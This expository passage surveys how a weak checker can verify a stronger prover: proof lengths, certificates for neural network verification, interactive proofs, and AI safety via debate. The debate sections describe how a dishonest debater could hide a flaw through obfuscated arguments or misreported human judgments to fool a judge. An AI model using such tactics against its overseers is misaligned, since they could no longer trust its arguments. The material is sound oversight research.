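AI systems weakened the case for the assumption in late 2026. In October, Anthropic and others refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain logic problems. Within a day, *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* (Rousseau, 2026) used the counting method from that refutation to prove that an algorithm can factor N without randomness in less time than any fixed positive power of N, for large enough N. The previous best bound was about N^(1/5).

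Google's AI system Cogentic improved on this in November by proving a bound known as L[1/3], according to Faisal's *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (2026). Under this bound, the logarithm of the running time grows roughly like the cube root of the number of digits. This running time is still slower than polynomial time. An industry expert quoted in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) notes that the result proves the speed of an existing method without unproven assumptions, and does not provide a faster one.

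There may also be unpublished results. On 2 December, US agencies said that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The next day, a British official confirmed a new and valid discovery but would not name the algorithms (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda infers from the official guidance that the problem is with 256-bit elliptic curves, which do not depend on factoring. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he writes that RSA, the best-known encryption system based on factoring, "might" be fine for now. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the *Financial Times* for the claim that RSA is unaffected, but *Prince* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief executive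 of the internet company Cloudflare warned about "anything that uses RSA". According to *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026), no AI company had publicly announced an algorithm that breaks RSA as of 3 December.

PV₁ can prove that AKS never rejects a prime exactly when there is a polynomial-time program that PV₁ proves will find, for every n > 1 that AKS rejects, a divisor strictly between 1 and n. The discovery of a polynomial-time factoring algorithm would not be enough, because PV₁ might not be able to prove that the algorithm finds these divisors. A practical attack on RSA would not necessarily run in polynomial time.

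## How long a certificate must be

Even if a proof uses only axioms that the checker accepts, it can be too long for the checker to read. Researchers who study proof length mostly work with propositional formulas, which combine true-or-false variables using "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬).

Engineers translate many questions about chips and software into such formulas. For example, "this circuit with 100 input bits never switches on the alarm" becomes the claim that a certain formula is never true. Proving this requires no strong axioms, because trying all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs would settle it. The overseer needs a certificate much shorter than that search.

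### Proof systems

A formula is *satisfiable* if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true, and a *tautology* if every assignment does. A single satisfying assignment certifies that a formula is satisfiable. A certificate that a formula is unsatisfiable, or equivalently that its negation is a tautology, must rule out every assignment.

Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow gave the standard definition of such certificates in 1979, and *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) still uses it. A *proof system* is a polynomial-time program that turns every string into a tautology and produces every tautology from at least one string. Each string is a proof of the tautology the program outputs for it. For instance, the program might read a textbook proof and output its last line, or output p ∨ ¬p if the proof contains a mistake.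 The system is sound because it outputs only tautologies, and complete because it can output all of them.

This definition doesn't restrict the axioms. For example, if ZFC is consistent, there is a proof system in which a proof of a formula is a ZFC proof that the formula is a tautology.

A proof system is *polynomially bounded* if, for some fixed c, every tautology of length n has a proof of length at most nᶜ. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a certificate. Cook and Reckhow proved that a polynomially bounded proof system exists exactly when NP = coNP.

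- Suppose a polynomially bounded system exists. Then every tautology has a short certificate. A program can quickly translate any coNP question into the question whether some formula is a tautology, so "yes" answers to coNP questions have short certificates too, and the two classes are the same.
- Suppose NP = coNP. Whether a formula is a tautology is a coNP question, because an assignment that makes it false certifies "no". It is then also an NP question, and the program that checks the "yes" certificates gives us a polynomially bounded proof system.

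Most complexity theorists expect that NP ≠ coNP. If they are right, then for every polynomial-time checker, whatever its axioms, some tautologies have no short certificates. A proof that NP ≠ coNP would also prove P ≠ NP, which was still open on 24 November 2026. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), written that day, discusses the new AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue that researchers had long considered a warm-up for P ≠ NP.

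### Three pigeons and two holes

The best-known test case is the *pigeonhole principle*: n + 1 pigeons cannot each have a hole to themselves if there are only n holes. For pigeons a, b and c and holes 1 and 2, let a1 mean "pigeon a is in hole 1", and so on. Nine conditions describe the impossible arrangement:

- Every pigeon has a hole: a1 ∨ a2, b1 ∨ b2, c1 ∨ c2.
- No two pigeons share hole 1: ¬a1 ∨ ¬b1, ¬a1 ∨ ¬c1, ¬b1 ∨ ¬c1.
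- No two pigeons share hole 2: ¬a2 ∨ ¬b2, ¬a2 ∨ ¬c2, ¬b2 ∨ ¬c2.

Each condition is a *clause*, an "or" of variables and negated variables. *Resolution* is a proof system with one main rule: from A ∨ x and B ∨ ¬x, infer A ∨ B. A *refutation* derives the empty clause, which cannot be true. Here is one for the nine clauses:

1. ¬a1 ∨ b2, from b1 ∨ b2 and ¬a1 ∨ ¬b1
2. ¬a1 ∨ ¬c2, from line 1 and ¬b2 ∨ ¬c2
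3. ¬a1 ∨ c2, from c1 ∨ c2 and ¬a1 ∨ ¬c1
4. ¬a1, from lines 2 and 3
5. a2, from line 4 and a1 ∨ a2
6. ¬b2, from line 5 and ¬a2 ∨ ¬b2
7. ¬c2, from line 5 and ¬a2 ∨ ¬c2
8. b1, from line 6 and b1 ∨ b2
9. c1, from line 7 and c1 ∨ c2
10. ¬c1, from line 8 and ¬b1 ∨ ¬c1
11. The empty clause, from lines 9 and 10

Lines 1 to 4 show that pigeon a cannot be in hole 1, because b and c would then both be in hole 2. The remaining lines rule out hole 2 in the same way.

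With n holes there are about n³/2 clauses, so 100 holes give 505,101. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of the shortest resolution refutation grows exponentially with n. Roughly, a clause can express which pigeons might be where, but not how many pigeons there are.

*Frege systems* are the proof systems of logic textbooks. Each line can be any formula, and there are finitely many rules, such as "from p and p → q, infer q". In 1987 Samuel Buss found polynomial-length Frege proofs of the pigeonhole principle. His formulas count the pigeons in binary, and the proof shows that the total would have to be both n + 1 and at most n.

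Cook and Reckhow had already found a proof that removes one pigeon and one hole at a time. To remove pigeon c and hole 2, we move any pigeon in hole 2 to the hole that c occupied. Pigeon a is then in hole 1 if a1 ∨ (a2 ∧ c1) is true. Each new formula contains three old ones, so after n rounds the formulas written out in full have about 3ⁿ symbols. *Extended Frege* avoids this growth by allowing a short name for each new formula.

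A Frege checker is hardly more complicated than a resolution checker, but its certificates for the same fact can be exponentially shorter.

### Where the lower bounds stand

| Proof system | What a line can express | Proved minimum length for some formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | A clause | Exponential |
| Resolution over parities | An "or" of equations modulo 2, such as x + y + z = 1 | Exponential, since September 2026 |
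| Bounded-depth Frege | A formula with a fixed number of layers of "and" and "or" | Exponential |
| Bounded-depth Frege with modular counting | The same, with gates that count modulo a prime | Superpolynomial for two layers, since October 2026 |
| Frege | Any formula | No superpolynomial bound |
| Extended Frege | Any formula, with abbreviations | No superpolynomial bound |

A superpolynomial bound grows faster than every fixed power of the formula's length. *Exponential Gaps Between Intuitionistic Linear Extended Frege Systems* (2026) describes proving such a lower bound for Frege as a major open problem. Strong lower bounds exist for the Frege systems of some other logics, such as intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is true or false.

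AI systems contributed to both of the recent results in the table. *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (Braun, 2026) proves a lower bound for resolution over parities. It numbers the n = 2^ℓ holes in binary, so ℓ variables give each pigeon's hole. Once ℓ is at least 32, every refutation has more than exp(n/(32768ℓ²)) lines, which for ℓ = 32 is e¹²⁸, or about 4 × 10⁵⁵. Braun worked with Claude and GPT models, and Lean has checked the main results.

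*Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* (Conneryd, 2026) shows that random formulas are hard for a system that reasons with polynomials, then uses a conversion by Pang to obtain the bound for two layers. For three or more layers, the conversion needs stronger bounds on the polynomials than anyone has proved for formulas of polynomial size, and Conneryd shows that such bounds do not hold for these random formulas. Conneryd credits ChatGPT with most of the ideas for the proofs.

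Another approach restricts how a Frege proof reuses its lines. In a *tree-like* proof, each derived line supports only one later line, so a line needed twice must be derived twice. *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems* (de Rezende, Ghannane and colleagues, 2026) also limits the length of each line. It shows that for any limit from roughly n² up to nearly 2ⁿ, there are formulas in n variables, slightly longer than the limit, that require superpolynomially many steps. The formulas falsely state that a random graph contains a large group of points all joined to one another.

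The method assigns each line a number, in a way adapted to the set of possible lines. The final contradiction gets 1, and anything that follows from a single clause of the formula gets a tiny number. The starting lines' numbers must add up to 1, so the certificate needs many starting lines. The bound holds even if the system can draw any valid conclusion from two lines. If the limit were somewhat higher, one line could hold the whole formula, and the contradiction would follow immediately.

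The result doesn't extend to ordinary Frege systems. We can make any Frege proof tree-like, but the known method may multiply the length of the lines by the number of lines, which breaks the limit.

Even basic arithmetic can produce hard formulas. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) proves that the identity (xy)z = x(yz), written as a propositional formula about n-bit numbers, is hard to prove in both resolution and bounded-depth Frege. A checker limited to those systems would have difficulty handling a routine question about a multiplication circuit.

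Short certificates can also be hard to find. In 2019 Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved that, unless P = NP, no algorithm finds resolution refutations in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. Their proof uses formulas that encode the statement "F has a resolution refutation of length s", where F is a formula with n variables. If F is unsatisfiable but has no refutation that short, resolution needs at least 2^(cs/n) steps to prove that none exists, where c is a positive constant. So when a prover reports that no shorter certificate exists, an overseer shouldn't expect a short resolution proof of that claim. Arteche and colleagues show that bounded-depth Frege can prove many such claims in *quasipolynomial* length, which is slightly more than polynomial.

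### Turning one general proof into many short ones

Bounded arithmetic provides a way to produce short propositional proofs. Suppose PV₁, the theory of polynomial-time reasoning, proves that every number x passes a quick test R. For each n, we can express the claim that R accepts every n-bit number as a propositional formula, with a variable for each bit of x and for each gate of a circuit that computes R. Cook showed in 1975 how to turn the single PV₁ proof into Extended Frege proofs of all these formulas, with lengths polynomial in n.

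The translation turns each function in the PV₁ proof into a circuit and each step into a few lines about the circuit's gates. PV₁ justifies induction by binary search, and the translation uses a circuit for that search, because a chain of implications from 0 up to a 300-bit number could have 2³⁰⁰ links.

For example, PV₁ proves by induction that multiplication is associative. Extended Frege therefore has short proofs of this for every bit length n, but resolution and bounded-depth Frege do not. An overseer whose chip multiplies 64-bit numbers needs only the proof for n = 64, and a checker without any axioms about numbers can verify it.

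The translation also implies that if some formulas have no short Extended Frege proofs, PV₁ cannot prove the corresponding general statement. No one has proved a superpolynomial lower bound on the length of Extended Frege proofs, so this method has not yet shown any statement to be unprovable in PV₁. It has worked for T₂, the union of Buss's theories. Jeff Paris and Alex Wilkie showed how to translate proofs in T₂, with an added symbol for an unspecified relation, into bounded-depth Frege proofs of quasipolynomial length. The pigeonhole principle has no such proofs, so T₂ cannot prove it for an unspecified assignment of pigeons to holes.

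### Stronger axioms and shorter proofs

Kurt Gödel observed in 1936 that stronger axioms can shorten the proofs of theorems that were already provable. Let PA⁺ be PA with the extra axiom Con(PA), which states that PA is consistent. For every computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of PA has a proof of length n in PA⁺ but no proof of length f(n) or less in PA. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later found a short argument:

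1. For any sentence φ, PA⁺ proves "Con(PA) or φ" in a few lines, because Con(PA) is an axiom.
2. Suppose some f limited how much longer PA's proofs could be. To find out whether PA proves "Con(PA) or φ", we could check every PA proof up to the limit.
3. PA proves "Con(PA) or φ" exactly when PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves φ. So we could decide what this enlarged theory proves.
4. The enlarged theory is consistent by Gödel's second theorem, and no algorithm decides what a consistent extension of PA proves. So no such f exists.

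George Boolos gave an example in 1987. His premises define a function f that grows like the Ackermann function, and he also assumes that 1 has a property D and that n + 1 has D whenever n does. The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. With axioms about sets, the proof fits on about a page. In ordinary first-order logic, the number of symbols in any proof is at least 2^(2^(2^...)), a tower of 65,536 twos.

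An overseer who finds proofs too long can try adding an axiom, such as Con(PA), to shorten them instead of buying a faster machine. The pigeonhole formulas have short proofs in PA, because a prover can prove the principle once for all n and apply it to any case. If NP ≠ coNP, some families of tautologies have no polynomial-length proofs in PA or ZFC, but nobody has proved this for any particular family.

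### Neural networks as formulas

A neural network computes its output through layers of *neurons*. In a *ReLU network*, each neuron computes z, a weighted sum of earlier values plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Verification tools usually check an *input-output property*, which holds if the output satisfies a given linear inequality for every input in a given region. For example, the property might be that the network still gives "stop sign" a higher score than "speed limit" when each pixel of a photo of a stop sign changes by at most 1%.

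In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate such a property is NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem in NP. We can see why by turning a formula into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable:

- For each variable x, two neurons compute ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x). This equals the distance from x to ½, so it reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is 0 or 1.
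- For each clause, one neuron is used to compute 1 − ReLU(1 − s). Here s adds x for each variable in the clause and 1 − x for each negated variable. The result reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when s is at least 1, which for inputs of 0 and 1 means that the clause is true.

The network outputs the sum of these values. With v variables and m clauses, the output can reach v/2 + m if and only if the formula is satisfiable. The nine pigeonhole clauses, with six variables, give a network with 21 neurons. Its output is below 6/2 + 9 = 12 for every permitted input, because three pigeons don't fit into two holes.

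An input that makes the network violate the property is a short certificate of the violation, and the checker can verify it by running the network on that input. But if NP ≠ coNP, some networks that satisfy their property have no short certificate proving it.

NP-completeness doesn't specify how long verification must take in the worst case. Researchers used to rely on the exponential time hypothesis for that. It states that for some ε > 0, no algorithm solves every *3SAT* problem with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. A 3SAT problem asks whether a formula with at most three literals (variables or negated variables) per clause is satisfiable. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with algorithms that, according to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), need 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps. OpenAI checked its result in Lean. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*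 (许, 2026) reports that Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the hypothesis, found the first version of the proof completely unreadable, so a team of experts wrote a clearer one.

Brunner and colleagues recommend an older and weaker hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. One equivalent form is that no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are too slow to refute this. Brunner and colleagues prove that many old lower bounds still hold under the weaker hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent. The network above has only 2v + m neurons, so their method applies to it. If the weaker hypothesis is true, no algorithm can verify all networks with N neurons in 2^(N^(1−ε)) steps.

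In principle, the new algorithms also shorten certificates, because a record of a run that finds no solutions certifies that a formula is unsatisfiable. But they make no practical difference, since Majdoddin (2026) estimates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that, even with his improvements, Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier ones for general 3SAT only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. The lower bounds for resolution and the other proof systems above still hold because they don't assume either hypothesis.

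### Certificates for neural networks

Most exact solvers use *branch and bound*. The solver replaces each neuron with linear inequalities that allow a slightly wider range of outputs than the neuron can produce. If nothing that satisfies these inequalities violates the property, the solver is done. Otherwise it picks a neuron with input z and splits the problem into the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0, since the neuron is linear in each. It repeats this process until every case is decided.

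Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). The property is that y stays below 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5. The loose inequalities allow ReLU(x) to be as large as (x + 1)/2, so at x = 0.5 they allow y = 0.75, which doesn't settle the question. The solver therefore splits on the sign of x and looks for a violation, y ≥ 0.6, in each case:

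- If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) = 0, so y ≤ 0. This contradicts y ≥ 0.6.
- If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x. Since ReLU(2x − 1) is at least 0 and at least 2x − 1, we have y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x. Adding these gives 2y ≤ 1, which contradicts y ≥ 0.6.

The certificate is the tree of cases, with a list of multipliers for the inequalities at each leaf. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) sets out the conditions the checker tests. If the inequalities are Ax ≤ b, the multipliers λ must satisfy

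λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

The weighted sum of the inequalities is then 0 ≤ c for some negative number c, so they have no solution. In the second case above, the inequalities are y − x ≤ 0, y + x ≤ 1 and −y ≤ −0.6. With multipliers 1, 1 and 2, they add up to 0 ≤ −0.2. Gyula Farkas proved that every unsolvable system of linear inequalities has such multipliers. The checker must also confirm that the inequalities describe the network and that the cases cover all inputs.

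The checker only needs to do arithmetic with fractions, so it can be tiny compared with the solver. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) warns that even solvers designed to give exact answers have bugs and rounding errors, which an attacker could exploit. It also describes the first checker for neural network verification that has itself been proved correct. An older checker is built into the solver Marabou. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that a checker should meet a higher standard than the solver, ideally with a proof that it is sound.

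*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that the certificate replicates the solver's search tree, so an inefficient search produces a long certificate. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits can be exponential in the number of neurons, and that storing a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network.

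For the pigeonhole network, this kind of certificate must be exponentially long. With n holes, the tree has at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves if each split concerns one neuron and the leaves use only the loose inequalities. The useful splits are on whether a certain pigeon is in a certain hole, because splitting on a clause's neuron leaves one of the two cases with no new restriction. While every unplaced pigeon still has two available holes, the inequalities have a solution that puts half of the pigeon in each, so the solver cannot close the case. Each split that earlier splits don't already decide removes at most one hole from any pigeon's options. Every path to a leaf therefore has at least n − 1 such splits, and both outcomes of each need their own branch. With 100 holes, the certificate has at least 2⁹⁹ leaves.

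Solvers can shorten certificates with *cutting planes*, extra inequalities that exclude fractional solutions but no genuine ones. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives them from cases that the solver has already closed. In the pigeonhole network, every input in a violation must be 0 or 1. For three pigeons and hole 1, the inequalities a1 + b1 ≤ 1, a1 + c1 ≤ 1 and b1 + c1 ≤ 1 add up to 2(a1 + b1 + c1) ≤ 3. The sum a1 + b1 + c1 is therefore at most 1.5, and because it is a whole number, it is at most 1. Similar steps show that each hole contains at most one pigeon, however many pigeons there are. The n holes together then contain at most n pigeons, which contradicts the n + 1 that need places.

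The certificate now needs a single leaf and a polynomial number of steps to derive the extra inequalities. The checker needs a rounding rule and a way to confirm that the relevant inputs must be whole numbers. Other formulas still require exponentially long cutting-plane proofs.

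## Interactive proofs and debate with a stronger system

A certificate is a fixed text that the checker can only read, and for some true claims even the shortest certificate is probably too long. A checker that can also ask the prover random questions can verify many of these claims in a short conversation.

In an *interactive proof*, a prover and a polynomial-time checker exchange messages about a claim, and the checker then accepts or rejects. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the standard conditions:

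- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover can make the checker accept with certainty.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the checker accepts with probability at most δ, whatever the prover does and however much computing power it has.

Repetition makes the error tiny. If δ is 1/2, a false claim passes 40 independent runs with probability less than one in a trillion. The questions must be random, because a prover that could predict them all could write out its answers in advance, and the conversation would be an ordinary certificate.

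Four classes of yes-or-no questions measure how far different checkers can reach. Each contains the ones before it.

- **P:** a program can find the answer in polynomial time.
- **NP:** as before, every "yes" has a certificate that is short and quick to check.
- **PSPACE:** a program can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, though it may need exponential time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.
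- **NEXP:** every "yes" has a certificate of at most exponential length that a program can check in exponential time.

### The sum-check protocol

Suppose a circuit with three input bits switches on an alarm exactly when (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬y ∨ z) is true. This happens for four of the eight inputs. The *sum-check protocol* lets a prover convince a checker that the count is four without the checker trying the inputs.

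The checker first turns the formula into a polynomial, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. The result is

g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)(1 − y + yz).

Adding up g over the eight inputs gives 4. But g also has values at numbers such as 5, where the formula has no meaning, and the checker uses these to catch lies. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, a prime, so 101 counts as 0. An honest run goes as follows:

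1. The prover sends 2X + 1, the sum of g(X, y, z) over all choices of y and z. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 3, which add up to 4, as claimed. The checker picks a random number, say 5, at which the polynomial equals 11.
2. The prover sends 4Y² − 13Y + 10, the sum of g(5, Y, z) over both choices of z. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, as they should. The checker picks 3, which gives 7.
3. The prover sends 14 − 21Z, which is g(5, 3, Z). Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. The checker picks 10, which gives −196, or 6 modulo 101.
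4. The checker works out g(5, 3, 10) from the formula, also gets 6, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover falsely claims that the alarm never sounds, so that the sum is 0. Its first polynomial must have values at 0 and 1 that add up to 0, so it cannot send the true one. Here is one way it might continue, with the same random numbers:

| Required sum | Polynomial sent | True polynomial | Random number | Value sent | True value |
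|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − 2X | 2X + 1 | 5 | −9 | 11 |
| −9 | 24Y² − 53Y + 10 | 4Y² − 13Y + 10 | 3 | 67 | 7 |
| 67 | 14 + 39Z | 14 − 21Z | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Each lie forces another. At the end the checker computes g(5, 3, 10) = 6, compares it with 0, and rejects.

The prover escapes detection only if its polynomial agrees with the true one at a randomly chosen number. Two different polynomials of degree k agree at no more than k points, and the checker rejects any polynomial whose degree is too high. The degrees here are 1, 2 and 1, so the chance of escape is at most 4/101, or about 4%. A larger prime reduces this chance. For a formula with 100 variables and a million symbols, a prime above 2¹⁰⁰ brings it below 1 in 10²⁴, and the conversation has only 100 rounds.

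This lets the verifier check tautologies, which probably don't all have short certificates, because a formula is a tautology exactly when its negation is true for 0 assignments. But the prover has to add up about 2¹⁰⁰ values unless it finds a shortcut.

Adi Shamir extended the method to prove that IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has an interactive proof. Any PSPACE question can be written as a formula that alternates between "some" and "every". The protocol turns "every x" into a product of the values at x = 0 and x = 1, treats "some x" similarly, and adds steps that keep the polynomials' degrees low. No question outside PSPACE has an interactive proof, because a program with polynomial memory can work through every possible conversation one at a time and calculate the best prover's chance of success.

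### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second prover that argues the other side. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, play a zero-sum game in which they answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge, ultimately a human, decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Asked how many are in each half, she answers 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Bob points to the upper half, which contains 10. Alice must then split that range, and Bob again points to the part where she is lying. After seven splits she is defending the claim that 51 is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and test one number, finding that 51 = 3 × 17. About 1,000 splits would be enough to check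 a count of the primes with up to 300 digits, while the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10¹⁵⁰ steps.

The general argument uses the fact that any PSPACE question can be written as

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ... H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, ...),

where q is the question and H is a polynomial-time test. Alice chooses the values after "some" (∃), Bob chooses the values after "every" (∀), and the judge runs H. If the answer is "yes", Alice has a choice at each turn that wins whatever Bob does. If it is "no", Bob has one. So a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE, provided that both sides play optimally, the debate can have polynomially many steps, and the judge runs H without mistakes.

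Shorter debates can settle fewer questions. With no statements, the judge can settle only questions in P. With a single statement from Alice, the judge can settle questions in NP, because the statement serves as a certificate. One statement from each side extends this to Σ₂P, the questions of the form "is there an x such that every y passes?", with x and y of polynomial length. Debates with n statements reach level n of the *polynomial hierarchy*, and most complexity theorists expect every level to be larger than the one below.

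The judge doesn't have to read much of a long debate. In the protocol from *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes down the value of every gate in the judge's own computation, and Bob points to one gate that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice and checks that gate against its two inputs. This requires reading log₂ m + 3 bits for a circuit of m gates, or about 23 bits for a million gates. The paper proves that a judge who reads O(log n) bits (at most a constant times log n, for inputs of length n) can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE that allows some extra information for each input length. This result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

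### Oversight proposals by class

Evan Hubinger's 2020 post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* compares several oversight proposals by the complexity classes they access. A proposal accesses a class if a polynomial-time human has a strategy for training a model such that any optimal model answers every question in the class correctly. The human doesn't need to be able to verify the answers. His follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, proves that three of the proposals he had shown to access PSPACE also access EXP.

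| Class | Proposals |
|---|---|
| P | Imitating a human |
| PSPACE | Debate |
| EXP (solvable in exponential time) | Market making, weak amplification, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling |
| NEXP | Debate with cross-examination |
| R (solvable by some program that always halts) | Strong amplification, market making with pointers |

In *amplification*, a model learns to imitate a human who can consult the model. In approval-based amplification, it learns to produce answers that this human approves of. *Recursive reward modelling* trains a model on evaluations by a human who has AI help. In *market making*, one model predicts what the human will conclude, while another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. In the strong versions, messages can contain pointers to texts of any size, and the human reads only parts of these texts. *Cross-examination* lets the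 judge and debaters question separate copies of a debater, and the copies cannot see one another's answers.

The table is now mainly of historical interest. Its entries are lower bounds and describe only optimal models. A higher complexity class does not indicate greater safety, and later researchers have mostly studied how much computation honesty requires and what the human has to do.

### When the judge is a black box

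Sum-check ends with the checker evaluating a formula at numbers like 5, 3 and 10, instead of only 0 (false) and 1 (true). A human can judge whether a contract clause is fair, but not whether it would be fair if one of the facts were "5 true". Overseers can consult human judgment but can't write it out as a formula, so theorists model it as an *oracle*, a black box that everyone can query. A result *relativises* if it still holds when all parties have access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle is.

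IP = PSPACE does not relativise, meaning that it can fail when the computation has access to an oracle, such as a human judge. Suppose the answer depends on whether an odd number of 1,000 human judgments are "yes". A prover can change the result by misreporting one judgment, and a checker that verifies ten at random has a 1% chance of noticing. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem of Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that rules out efficient interactive proofs for oracle computations in general, for essentially this reason.

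The debate theorem does relativise, because the judge's test H can include questions to the human. In the example above, Bob would name the misreported judgment and the judge would ask the human about that one. This is the main theoretical argument for using two provers. The argument is weaker when the claim is about a mathematical formula or a program's code, because the overseer can inspect these and so can use sum-check.

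### The cost of honesty

The 2018 theorem allows debaters unlimited computing power. When their computing power is limited, a dishonest debater may be able to hide a flaw in an argument where nobody can find it. Beth Barnes called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it appeared in actual debates.

Factoring is a clear example. Let x be the product of two large secret primes. Both debaters can run the Rabin–Miller test and learn that x is composite. Alice still claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ten intervals, and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor. Bob knows that she is lying about at least one interval, but he would have to factor x to say which. If factoring is hard, Alice wins. Bob can know that a divisor exists without being able to find it, which is the same gap that arises with the axioms of PV₁.

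*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could check. Bob looks for a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater wins in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Let T be the number of steps in the full argument, S the memory it uses, and l the length of one question to the human.

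| Setting | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human answers | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | A constant number |
| Fixed answers, with cross-examination | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | A constant number |
| Variable answers, with cross-examination | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) |

In the last row, people may answer the same question differently, so Alice states the probability of each answer. In one of the paper's examples, she reviews research on caffeine and learning. She leaves out one study, saying that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge polls raters about the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

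K limits how sensitive the conclusion is to changes in the probabilities. If each probability changes by at most δ, the chance of reaching the conclusion changes by less than Kδ. K can be as large as T, and the method saves work only when K grows more slowly than √T. The number of questions can be large even when it is constant. For example, the published protocol calls for about 20 million samples of the disputed step when K = 1. Correct claims win with probability at least 3/5 and false ones with probability at most 2/5, and repetition can widen this gap.

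All these theorems assume that a human could in principle check the entire argument and that the debaters can accurately predict human judgments. If the problem requires finding a solution, the honest debater must also have one.

### Arguments that don't depend on one detail

Writing out every step may take too much computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) returns to splitting claims into parts but changes Bob's task. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a subclaim to split further and says whether Bob's estimate for it was too high or too low. She scores points when his later estimates are inconsistent with that estimate in the direction she named. A human judges the last subclaim.

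In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the ten intervals a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so the interval she picks probably has none, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01.

The theorem covers questions for which both "yes" and "no" have proofs that a human could check. An honest Alice wins only if she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims hardly affect the conclusion. Bob can defeat a dishonest Alice without either condition, but only on average over questions. He also needs more computing power than she does, by a factor that includes 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, that term is about a million.

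One can make an argument stable by collecting many independent pieces of evidence for each claim. If the pieces only look independent, the debate can approve something false, and the protocol cannot detect this.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can either choose a subclaim to pursue or show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses.

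Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding an error is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the conclusion, so Bob could object to the argument itself.

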